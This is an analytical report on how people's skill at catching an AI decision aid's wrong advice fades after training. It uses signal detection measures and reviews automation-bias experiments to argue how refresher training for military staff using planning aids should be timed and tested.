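# Skill decay and refresher intervals in training for reliance on AI decision aids

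## What reliance training teaches and how losing it would show

Reliance training is meant to teach people to accept an AI decision aid's correct advice and override its wrong advice. A decision aid is software that recommends an answer or action to a person, who then makes the decision. Most trained skills fade without practice, so an organisation that uses reliance training will want to know when to schedule a refresher, a later and usually shorter session that restores or maintains the skill. People miss errors they would once have caught if the refresher comes too late, but holding it too early wastes training time.

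The answer matters to armed forces because they are handing out AI tools quickly, and some of the decisions those tools support can kill people. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2026), reported that over 1.6 million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform in the first six months. Planning tools are at an earlier stage. Breaking Defense (2025) described an Air Force experiment, DASH-2, in which AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. In a later experiment, DASH-3, the Air Force rated 97 percent of the best tools' plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the human plans, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In July 2026, the Army took its own planning platform, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, to a large exercise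 at Fort Irwin, California.

### Four outcomes and four parts of the skill

In an invented example, a staff officer plans supply convoys with an aid that recommends a route for each one, which she can accept or override. If she accepts a sound route, the trucks arrive and she has saved an hour of map work. If she overrides a route that would send loaded trucks over a bridge too weak to carry them, she has caught an error. She can also fail by accepting the bad route (a missed error) or rejecting a good one (a needless override).

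Missed errors get most of the attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It calls following the system's wrong directions an error of commission. In an error of omission, the system gives no alert and the person therefore does nothing, so the officer has no recommendation to override. But the paper also discusses the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case in which a bias against the automation did the harm. Training people to reject every recommendation would be undesirable, even though it would eliminate missed errors.

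The officer needs four things to catch the bad bridge. She has to know where the aid fails, for example that its road data lag by a week after a flood. She has to follow a checking routine, which here means opening the engineers' latest bridge report before she accepts a route through the flooded area. She then has to judge from the report whether this particular route is wrong, which takes some skill when the report is two days old and the heaviest truck weighs just under the stated limit. Finally, she needs an override threshold, which is how much doubt she must have before she overrides the aid.

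Each of these could fade while the others stay. An officer might still describe the flood problem perfectly but no longer open the report. She might open it out of habit and misread it, or read it correctly, feel uneasy, and let the route through because the aid has been right all month. The checking routine seems especially likely to fade. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, a conclusion that experiments on reliance training can test directly.

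General courses about AI cover only part of what reliance training teaches. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026) describes a 48-hour elective that the US Army Command and General Staff College ran for 130 students in its 2026 course. Students learned how large language models work, what tokens are and how to build AI agents for their future units. An officer can know all of that without knowing that her routing aid goes wrong after floods.

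### Measuring overrides with d′ and c

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their readiness to give one answer rather than the other. Applied to overrides, it starts from H, the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides, and F, the share of right recommendations that they override. A perfect user would have H at 100 percent and F at zero.

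The theory assumes that every recommendation raises some amount of doubt in the user. Wrong advice raises more doubt on average, but the amounts vary, so the two kinds of advice form two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version takes to be equally wide. The user overrides whenever doubt passes a cut-off. Two numbers then describe the user:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The distance d′ between the peaks of the two curves measures override discrimination, the ability to tell wrong advice from right advice. The position c of the cut-off, relative to the midpoint between the peaks, measures the override threshold. A higher c means fewer overrides, whether justified or not.

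Suppose the officer works through 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are right. Before training, she overrides 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. At the end of the course, she overrides 16 of the wrong ones and still 8 of the right ones. Her discrimination has improved and her threshold has fallen. When an examiner tests her again months later, she overrides only about 13 of the 20 wrong ones. At least two different changes could produce that result.

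| State | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Right advice overridden (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct responses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82 |
| End of training | 16 (80%) | 8 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.22 | 88 |
| Later, discrimination lost | about 13 (66%) | about 16 (20%) | 1.28 | 0.22 | about 78 |
| Later, threshold raised | about 13 (66%) | about 4 (4%) | 2.12 | 0.64 | about 90 |

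If a trainee has lost discrimination, her ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) has returned to its pre-course level, while her threshold for rejecting advice has stayed low. She misses more errors and rejects twice as many good routes as before. If her threshold has risen, she can still tell good advice from bad as well as on the last day of training, but she needs more doubt before she rejects a route. A test that counts only missed errors gives the same score in both cases.

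Counting all correct responses is no better. By that measure, the officer with the raised threshold has improved since training, from 88 to about 90, although she now lets seven bad routes through instead of four. The officer with lost discrimination scores about 78, which is worse than before she took the course. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often mix up the two components and lead researchers to misleading conclusions.

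The two officers need different refreshers. The one who has lost discrimination needs practice on new cases, with feedback on which advice was wrong. Telling her to be more sceptical would only lower her threshold. With d′ at 1.28, she could catch 16 of the 20 errors again, but she would then override about 26 of the 80 good routes. The officer whose threshold has risen can already spot errors, so she might need only a reminder of how often the aid is wrong and how serious a missed error can be.

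It is unclear whether such a reminder works. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with mock AI advice and told some of them to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The warning did not help. People who received it gained slightly less from correct advice than those who did not, and were at most slightly better protected against wrong advice. The participants were novices who heard one instruction before a session, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained officer would respond to a specific reminder. It does give some reason to doubt that a general warning would work as a refresher.

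An examiner also can't tell from a low d′ which part of the skill an officer has lost, because forgotten knowledge, a skipped check and bad judgment all make it harder to tell wrong advice from right. The examiner can distinguish these causes by asking the officer to list the conditions in which the aid fails, recording whether she opens the bridge report, and then handing her the report and asking her to judge the advice.

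### When a higher threshold is the right one

A raised threshold need not be a fault. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the standard view that the threshold depends on the costs and benefits of the outcomes. It should also depend on how often the aid is wrong. In the equal-width model, the best value of c is ln(β)/d′, where β is the ratio of right to wrong advice, multiplied by the cost of a needless override and divided by the cost of a missed error.

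For the officer at the end of training, with four right recommendations to every wrong one, this gives a best c of about 0.65 if a missed error and a needless override are equally bad. That is almost exactly the raised threshold in the table. Her lower, trained threshold of 0.22 is better only if a missed error is about two and a half times as bad as a needless override. With trucks on a weak bridge it is surely worse than that, but whoever runs an exercise has to decide how the two failures compare before marking anyone down.

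The best threshold for overriding an aid is much higher when the aid is more accurate. If an aid is right 97 percent of the time (the figure the Air Force gave for the best plans in DASH-3) and a missed error does as much harm as a needless override, an officer with a d′ of 2.12 does best by overriding only about 28 percent of the wrong recommendations. Her trained threshold would be best only if a missed error did about twenty times as much harm as a needless override. So a rising share of missed errors may mean only that the aid has improved and its user has noticed.

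### Keeping the measurement steady

Researchers define d′ and c differently, so published figures need some care. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same two formulas but count acceptances where the definitions above count overrides, so their d′ means the same thing but their c has the opposite sign. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and examined cases where a person's own judgment conflicted with the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and rejected it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. In terms of overrides, H is 80 percent and F is 66 percent, giving a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. These people caught most errors simply because they rejected most advice they disagreed with.

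The participants in the experiment by Peters and Scharlau look like the opposite type. Their final answers matched 45 percent of the wrong advice and 86 percent of the right advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.5, close to the invented officer's scores before her training. Part of the contrast probably comes from differences in the tasks and the people. But part of it comes from the denominator, since Berger and colleagues left out every case in which the person agreed with the AI from the start, and the other figures include those cases. Either choice is defensible, but an examiner who switches from one to the other between the end of training and a later test will find an apparent change in skill even if there was none.

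With only 20 wrong recommendations, one officer's fall from 16 catches to 13 could easily be luck, so the comparison needs many more trials or a group of officers. Perfect scores cause a technical problem because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix, which Peters and Scharlau also apply, is to add half a case to each count, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. Wrong advice also comes up too rarely in ordinary work for a test. If the aid is correct 97 percent of the time, an officer would see 20 wrong recommendations only after about 670 in total. Examiners therefore have to use seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations they plant in an exercise to see whether the user catches them.

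### Decay, growing trust and obsolete knowledge

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill without practice. The retention interval is the time between the last practice and the test, and the acquisition gain is the improvement from before training to the end of training. Showing decay requires measurements before the course, at its end, and after the retention interval. Without the score from the end of the course, nobody can tell an officer who has forgotten from one who never learned. The amount of decay found also depends on the measure. In the example, training raised H by 30 percentage points, and H was about 14 points lower in both later states, a loss of a little under half of the gain. Measured by d′, however, one officer has lost the entire gain and the other has lost none of it.

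An officer can also start missing errors without having forgotten anything, because their trust in a reliable aid has grown. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He still knew how to take an exit. This kind of trust can grow in someone who uses the aid every day, whereas skill decay requires a period in which the person does not exercise the skill itself, even if they keep using the tool. Growing trust should show first as a higher c, but it can also lower d′ once the officer stops checking, so c and d′ alone will not always be enough to identify the cause.

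Asking trainees how much they trust the aid is a weak substitute for testing them. Peters and Scharlau lowered the accuracy of their mock AI from 90 percent to 75, 60 and finally 45 percent, then restored it. Performance returned to its earlier level, but reported trust stayed down.

The remaining cause is a change in the aid. Suppose the developer replaces the routing model, and the new version handles floods well but misreads winter road closures. The officer remembers her training perfectly, but it is now out of date. Such changes may happen often. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for vendor arrangements that let it deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The Army built COA-GPT so that researchers can easily swap its components, as DVIDS's *Army data researchers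 reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* explains.

Users may get little warning of such a change. Kahn and colleagues note that when Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and sent out a software update meant to keep drivers engaged, it gave drivers a skippable text summary but no training. They recommend that makers of systems likely to be upgraded explain to existing users how the new design differs from the old one. Users may also not notice a change on their own. In the image experiment, the first drop in the AI's accuracy, from 90 to 75 percent, hardly changed reported trust or distrust.

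A retest can tell these causes apart if it is designed to. If the test includes seeded errors typical of both the old model and the new one, an officer whose knowledge is obsolete will catch the first kind and miss the second. Comparing officers who used the aid throughout with officers who spent the same months away from it helps to separate growing trust from decay. Officers need a refresher after a set time if the cause is decay, but they need one as soon as the model is updated, even if they finished the course the week before.

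## What reliance training changes by the end of the course

How much people gain from reliance training, and so how much they could later lose, depends heavily on the training method. People who have seen an aid fail in practice check it more closely afterwards and catch more of its later failures, at least if they are the same kind of failure. Telling people that an aid can be wrong has smaller and less consistent effects. In one experiment, teaching students how ChatGPT works seems only to have made them reject more good advice.

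### Practising with an aid that fails

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology published between 2006 and 2010. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and the researchers used the log of their clicks to measure how thoroughly each student had checked. The aid predates today's AI tools, but its users faced the same choice between accepting a recommendation and overriding it.

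In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 students and later excluded one. They warned everyone that the aid could fail. Half of the students then practised for an hour with an aid that missed two faults out of ten, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. The other half practised with an aid that caught all ten. In a test later in the same session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with failures. The groups were small (the percentages represent about eight students out of ten and two out of eleven), but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

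The practice did not help students resist wrong advice, though. On the last fault of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with roughly equal numbers from each group. Neither group had seen a false diagnosis during practice. An earlier Berlin experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite result. Students who practised with false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system any more closely while the alarm was silent.

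Trainees seem to learn that one function of the aid is unreliable, rather than to be careful with the aid in general. An officer who has practised spotting routes over weak bridges might be no better at spotting a wrong fuel estimate from the same software. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid has. They also point out that this narrowness is partly good, since someone who distrusted the whole aid after one kind of failure would start rejecting sound advice.

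The same experiment had a second overlooked fault, the thirteenth. This time only 22 percent of the students without failure practice missed it, against 18 percent of the others. They had apparently learned almost as much from a single failure during the test as the other group had from practice. A refresher might therefore not need to be long. The same effect complicates retests, because the first seeded error can retrain the person being tested. A good estimate of d′ needs many trials, but only the response to the first error cleanly measures what the officer still remembered. Examiners can reduce the problem by withholding feedback until the end, or by testing a large group on one error each.

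Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested responses to wrong diagnoses with a larger sample. Their 88 students spent about four hours learning the system and how to diagnose faults by hand, passed a test on it, and were warned to cross-check the aid every time. The main session began with a false diagnosis for half of them and ended with one for all of them, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, nine (20 percent) followed the final false diagnosis, compared with two (5 percent) of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

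*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, published in the same year, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Reichenbach and colleagues' result fits that conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because one early failure cut errors by about three-quarters. There were only eleven errors in total, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

It is harder to tell whether the students improved their discrimination or lowered their threshold, becoming more willing to override any diagnosis. Neither experiment reports how often people rejected correct diagnoses, which is needed to calculate d′ and c. Both do report how much people checked. In the 2010 experiment, students who had met the early failure looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92 percent for the others. In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the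 false diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, against 49 percent for those who accepted it. At least part of the gain was probably discrimination, because people who look at more of the evidence are better placed to tell right from wrong.

Reichenbach and colleagues also questioned the students right after the final failure and worked out why eleven had followed the aid. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. The last person knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

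A log entry showing that an officer opened the bridge report does not prove that she took it in, so the examiner should also ask her what it contained.

### Warning people about AI errors

A warning takes almost no effort to give, so it would be convenient if it worked as well as practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians classifying pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled each picture. It was wrong on 10 of 60 pictures, always those with one particular near-even mixture of cells. These pictures were not hard to classify, since people working without the AI in the third experiment got only 4 percent of them wrong.

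In the first experiment, 175 university students heard either that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 percent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Students who heard the error rate followed 13 percent of the wrong recommendations, those who heard the accuracy rate followed 20 percent, and those who heard nothing followed 29 percent. Only the difference between the error-rate group and the uninformed group was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI, because the uninformed students relied on it more over time while those who heard the error rate stayed as careful as at the start.

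The second experiment used a general message that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. Among 198 adults recruited online, those who read the message followed about 17 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 30 percent for those who did not. Vicente and Matute then repeated the experiment with 243 people, 78 of whom worked without the AI. Among the rest, the figures were 32 percent with the message and 35 percent without it, and the difference was not significant. When the original experiment and the repeat were combined, the figures were about 24 percent with the message and 32 percent without it.

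Every picture had only two possible answers, so anyone who misclassified a picture that the AI had labelled correctly must have rejected its advice. The published averages can therefore be used to estimate d′ and c. The fairest comparison is between the pictures the AI got wrong and those with the reverse mixture of cells, which was also close to even, that the AI got right.

| Experiment | Information about errors | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d′ | c |
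|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 71% | 5% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| First | "80% correct" | 80% | 6% | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| First | "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% | 2.60 | 0.17 |
| Second | None | about 70% | 6% | 2.09 | 0.51 |
| Second | General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.51 | 0.30 |
| Third | None | 65% | 3% | 2.27 | 0.75 |
| Third | General warning | 68% | 5% | 2.11 | 0.59 |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages, which hide large differences between people, and because the two kinds of picture may not have been equally difficult. Still, in the first two experiments, the people who heard about errors overrode more of the wrong advice but hardly any more of the right advice, so their threshold fell and their discrimination rose. In the third, the threshold fell a little and discrimination did not improve.

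The sentence about AI errors contained no information about tissue, so it probably improved discrimination by making people look at the picture before copying the label, which was enough in such an easy task. If that is right, a warning should do much less when users cannot easily tell the answer even after looking. The failed warning in the experiment by Peters and Scharlau fits this idea, because their participants found the images hard. Without AI advice, their average d′ for telling the two kinds of image apart was 0.95, which for an unbiased person means about 68 percent correct. With the advice, d′ rose by 0.85 for people told to stay sceptical and by 0.89 for people given only a neutral description. The sceptical group accepted 77 percent of all advice and the other group 78 percent, so the threshold barely moved either.

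The idea can't explain why the same warning had so little effect in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where the task was as easy as in the second. A warning may have a small effect that shows up only in some samples. An armed force whose reliance training consists of a warning should therefore be careful about blaming a poor retest score on forgetting, because the warning may not have produced any gain in the first place.

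Knowing how often the aid fails is also not enough. At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated the AI's error rate, which was about 17 percent. The group that had been told nothing guessed 22 percent, closer than either informed group, yet it had followed wrong advice most often. In the convoy example, an officer might know roughly how many of the aid's routes are bad but still approve the bad ones.

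Confidence can also change without a matching change in discrimination. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, before and after seeing a very accurate AI's predictions. Three groups each saw a different version of those predictions. The group shown cautious probabilities became more cautious, and its calibration error, which is zero when stated confidence matches actual accuracy, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. But accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups. The experiment did not teach participants when to override an AI, but it suggests that a course can leave people suitably unsure without making them better at spotting errors.

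### Teaching people how AI works

Courses on AI usually explain how the technology works and where it goes wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short version of this. They randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52 percent of the wrong ones, and the text did not significantly reduce that share. According to a University of Warwick summary of the experiment, students who read the text ignored more of the correct recommendations. If so, they became more likely to reject advice without getting better at choosing which advice to reject, and their d′ went down.

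A longer lesson that included practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how large language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and worked through examples in small groups. They predicted whether a given prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the response and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed.

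Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 67 percent in the other group. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74 against 79 percent). Their average d′ was 0.53, against 0.28 for the other group, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = .15). Here d′ measures how well pupils could spot a bad question to the AI, rather than a bad answer from it.

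Two other results are closer to measures of overriding. The workshop pupils were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and after accepting a poor prompt they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on the problems they noticed more than it helped them notice problems. However, the school assigned whole classes rather than individuals, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

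The participants in all of these experiments were students, school pupils or adults recruited online, so similar results for people who use decision aids at work would help. Professionals know their subject far better, which should make wrong advice easier to spot but does not mean they use good advice well. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, cites a randomised study in which access to a large language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone outperformed them. That study did not train physicians in when to rely on the model, but it suggests that professionals can fail to benefit from good advice. The Berlin experiments do not show how to correct that.

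### Few tests after a delay

Almost all of these gains were measured on the day of the training. In the Berlin experiments, the students experienced the instructive failure and took the test in the same session, at most about two hours apart. Vicente and Matute's online participants finished the whole task in about 14 minutes. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, the longest gap among these experiments, but they did not test the pupils at the end of the workshop. Their results therefore show a gain after two days, but not whether it had already shrunk.

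De Jong writes that most research on AI-assisted decisions evaluates its methods within single sessions, so it can't show whether the effects last. Many of those methods also work differently from training. In one of the best known, the software makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce overreliance. But de Jong worries that people who reflect only when a program tells them to may answer the prompts by rote after a while, or stop reflecting once the prompts disappear. An officer may have to work with a different tool next year, so what matters is what she still does without the prompts.

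Studies that do follow people for longer tend not to measure whether reliance skills last after training. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people's unaided accuracy fell over four weeks of AI use, but they had received no reliance training. A driving-simulator study that followed up after four months measured drivers' trust in the automation, not whether they could tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

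Reported trust stayed low in the experiment by Peters and Scharlau even after performance had recovered. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who met an early failure reported much less trust in the aid straight afterwards, but their trust gradually returned to its starting level over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not slip in the meantime. Anyone judging by a questionnaire at that point would have thought the lesson had worn off, when the students were still looking at nearly every reading they needed. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since a driver can remain suspicious of an automated system for months after forgetting which situations it handles badly.

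In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who said they trusted medical AI more also followed more of the wrong advice. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.42, which leaves more than 80 percent of the variation in following wrong advice unexplained. In the French school, what pupils said about AI beforehand had practically no relation to how well they did with it (a correlation of 0.01). Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether d′ or c had changed.

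## Why daily use of an AI aid may not count as practice

After a reliance course, an officer usually goes back to a job in which she uses the aid every day. That use may not keep her skill fresh, because the skill is catching bad advice, and someone with a good aid can work for weeks without having to catch any.

### How rarely ordinary work provides practice

For this skill, non-use means a period in which a person does not practice telling wrong advice from right, even if they use the aid. Ordinary work fully exercises the skill only when the aid gives wrong advice, the person really checks it, and they later find out whether they judged it correctly.

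Suppose the convoy officer receives 40 recommendations a week, 3 percent of them are wrong, and she learns the outcome in a quarter of cases. These numbers are assumptions. On average, she then receives 1.2 wrong routes a week and learns the outcome of 0.3 a week. Even if she checks every route, she gets feedback on a wrong one only about once every three weeks. The Berlin students who practised with a failing aid met two failures in an hour, and she would need nearly seven weeks to get feedback on that many.

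A more accurate aid makes practice rarer still.

| Share of advice that is right | Wrong recommendations per week | Weeks per corrected error if she checks everything | Weeks per corrected error if she checks half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 97% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 99.5% | 0.2 | 20 | 40 |

Errors also occur irregularly. With an aid that is right 99 percent of the time, more than one in four officers who checked everything would go 13 weeks without correcting an error.

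The outcomes a user learns about may not be the most useful ones. If she accepts the aid's route over a weak bridge, she will hear about it when the trucks have to turn back. If she overrides it, no truck goes that way, and she may never find out whether the bridge would have held. In ordinary work, she therefore tends to find out when she has missed the aid's error, but not when she has overridden it needlessly.

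The officer may also get practice with the wrong type of error. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with one type of failure did not help students with another. If the aid's errors are split evenly among routes, fuel estimates and timings, the officer gets corrected practice on each type only once every ten weeks.

### Three officers

Officers who use an AI aid every day may still be in a period of non-use for some of the skills they were taught. Suppose three officers took the same course six months ago. Adams has moved to a post without the aid and practises none of those skills. Baker uses the aid every day but accepts whatever it recommends, and so gets no practice in checking it. Clark uses it every day and checks every recommendation but has found no errors, and so has had no practice in overriding a wrong one.

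Adams clearly is, but she may be better off than she seems. If she plans convoys by hand in her new post, she still reads bridge reports every week, a skill she will need when she next has to judge the aid's advice.

Baker is also in a period of non-use, although her login record looks perfect, and her trust in the aid is probably growing. She might learn only from accepting a bad route and seeing it go wrong. The Berlin students learned a lot from a single overlooked failure, so such an event could start her checking again, but it would leave a convoy stranded.

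Clark is the hard case because she uses part of the skill, the checking routine, 40 times a week, but never practises recognising a bad route, or at least never knows that she has met one. Her clean record should also worry her commander. If 3 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the chance of receiving no wrong ones in four weeks is below 1 percent, so if she has found none after a month, she is almost certainly missing errors. If the aid is right 99 percent of the time, that chance is about 20 percent, and her clean record would be much weaker evidence that she is missing errors.

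Missing an AI's errors without hearing about them can be worse than no practice at all. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave 86 medical students the same kind of tissue pictures that Vicente and Matute used to test warnings. The students first had to show that they could apply the rule for classifying the pictures. Half then worked with a simulated AI that, as in those experiments, was always wrong about one mixture of cells, while the other half worked alone. Neither group received feedback. When everyone then classified new pictures without help, the students who had used the AI made more errors on that mixture than the others. They seem to have picked up the AI's mistake, even though they had started with a simple rule that contradicted it. The researchers tested them straight afterwards, so we don't know how long the mistake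 lasts.

So Adams and Baker are getting no practice, and Clark is practicing checking but not judging bad advice. A unit that wants to know how long an officer has gone without practice should count from the last time she caught or missed an error and learned about it, not from the last time she opened the software.

### Verification Learning Theory

Christoph Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory*, an October 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, mathematically models the link between a reliable aid and lost practice. In the model, a person judges whether evidence supports a claim. An AI assistant offers a verdict, the person answers, and a separate source then explains the correct answer and the rule behind it.

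In one example, a sports drink is claimed to help adults who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. To check the claim, a person has to ask whether the trial studied the kind of people the claim is about, and do so before reading the explanation. An honest attempt counts as a check even if the answer is wrong, but copying a right answer from the assistant does not.

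The model gives the probability q that a person checks a claim as

q = T + (1 − T) × h(r, s, ℓ)

T is 1 if people must check to complete the task, and 0 if they can copy the assistant's verdict. When T is 1, people always check. When T is 0, they check with probability h, which falls with the assistant's perceived reliability r and with the effort ℓ of checking, and rises with people's confidence s in their own judgment. (Trattner writes c for this confidence, but here c already stands for the override threshold.) An aid with an "accept" button has a T of 0, so its users check with probability h.

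Perceived reliability starts from what people have heard about the assistant and moves towards what they see:

r = (κr₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here r₀ is the reliability users were told to expect, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, m is the number of those that proved right, and κ is the weight they give to what they were told, measured in verdicts. Suppose an instructor tells an officer that the aid is wrong one time in ten, and she gives this the weight of ten verdicts. After she has seen 40 verdicts, 39 of them right, her estimate of the aid's reliability has risen from 90 to 96 percent. If the model is correct, the effect of a warning given at the end of a course weakens within weeks of work with a good aid, and users check the aid less as it does.

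The last step links checks to memory. The strength A of a rule at time t is

A(t) = ln[e^β + Σ wⱼ(t − tⱼ)^(−dⱼ)]

where β is how well the person knew the rule before practice. Each practice claim j leaves a trace that fades at a rate dⱼ as time passes. The trace has a weight w of 1 if the person checked and a much smaller weight if they only read the explanation. Someone who copies 100 correct verdicts may thus remember less than someone who checked 20.

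Trattner ran the model with 1,000 sets of parameter values and a test 90 days after practice. On average, the simulated people checked 16 percent of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40 percent when they had heard that it made errors but saw none, and 57 percent when they saw it make errors. Requiring them to check every claim raised their later accuracy by a median of 5.8 percentage points compared with those who could copy from an assistant they believed was always right. Trattner collected no data, and he states that the figures follow from his assumptions and are not evidence that people learn this way.

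A proper test of the theory would use a task that forces people to check. The strict version of the theory predicts that doubts about the assistant would then make no difference to what people remember, because doubt helps people learn only by prompting them to check. A rival account holds that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly, so it should still help a little. Trattner calculates that an experiment would need about 530 people in each group to show that any such effect is smaller than two points.

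Clark could get more useful practice under the theory than under the definition used above, because the theory counts a check of correct advice as much as a check of wrong advice, as long as a correct explanation follows. If she learned the outcome of a quarter of her 40 weekly recommendations, she would get ten pieces of useful practice a week instead of one every three weeks. Nobody has tested which count is closer to the truth. The Berlin experiments don't distinguish between them, because the students who practised with a flawless aid were free to skip their checks, and both accounts predict that they would learn less. Clark may well learn what a sound route looks like from seeing sound ones. But an outcome report of only "convoy arrived" is a poor substitute for the explanations in Trattner's model, which include the rule that decides each case.

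He also says the theory doesn't cover everyday oversight or what happens to skills people already have. Both exclusions apply to an officer who is back at work after a course. In her case, the theory is at most a reason to expect that a trusted aid will reduce checking and that less checking will weaken memory.

### A month of help from an accurate chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, by Anku Rani and colleagues, reports the closest thing to a test over several weeks. They recruited 105 people online, of whom 67 passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, held at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

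With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone after using it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. In signal detection terms, people's sensitivity (d′) fell and their threshold for calling something fake rose.

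Like Baker and Clark, these people never received bad advice, because before the experiment the researchers removed the six items (out of 55) that the chatbot got wrong. Over the month, the share of people's messages that expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 21 to 28.5 percent.

Still, the experiment is weak evidence that AI use wore the skill away. It had no comparison group that did the same task for a month without AI, and such a group might also have declined, from boredom or because the later items happened to be harder. Also, if a month of assistance had damaged the skill itself, people should have done clearly worse at the start of the last session, before they used the chatbot, than at the start of the first. They scored 6.8 points lower, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .127). Rani and colleagues suggest that part of the larger drop came from fatigue or a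 dependence on the chatbot that wore off between sessions.

### Losing the task skill behind an override

An officer has to be able to judge routes herself to override a bad one. An aid that judges routes for her could weaken that ability, and then she would have trouble telling good routes from bad even when she checked them conscientiously. Her d′ would fall even though she remembered everything from her reliance course.

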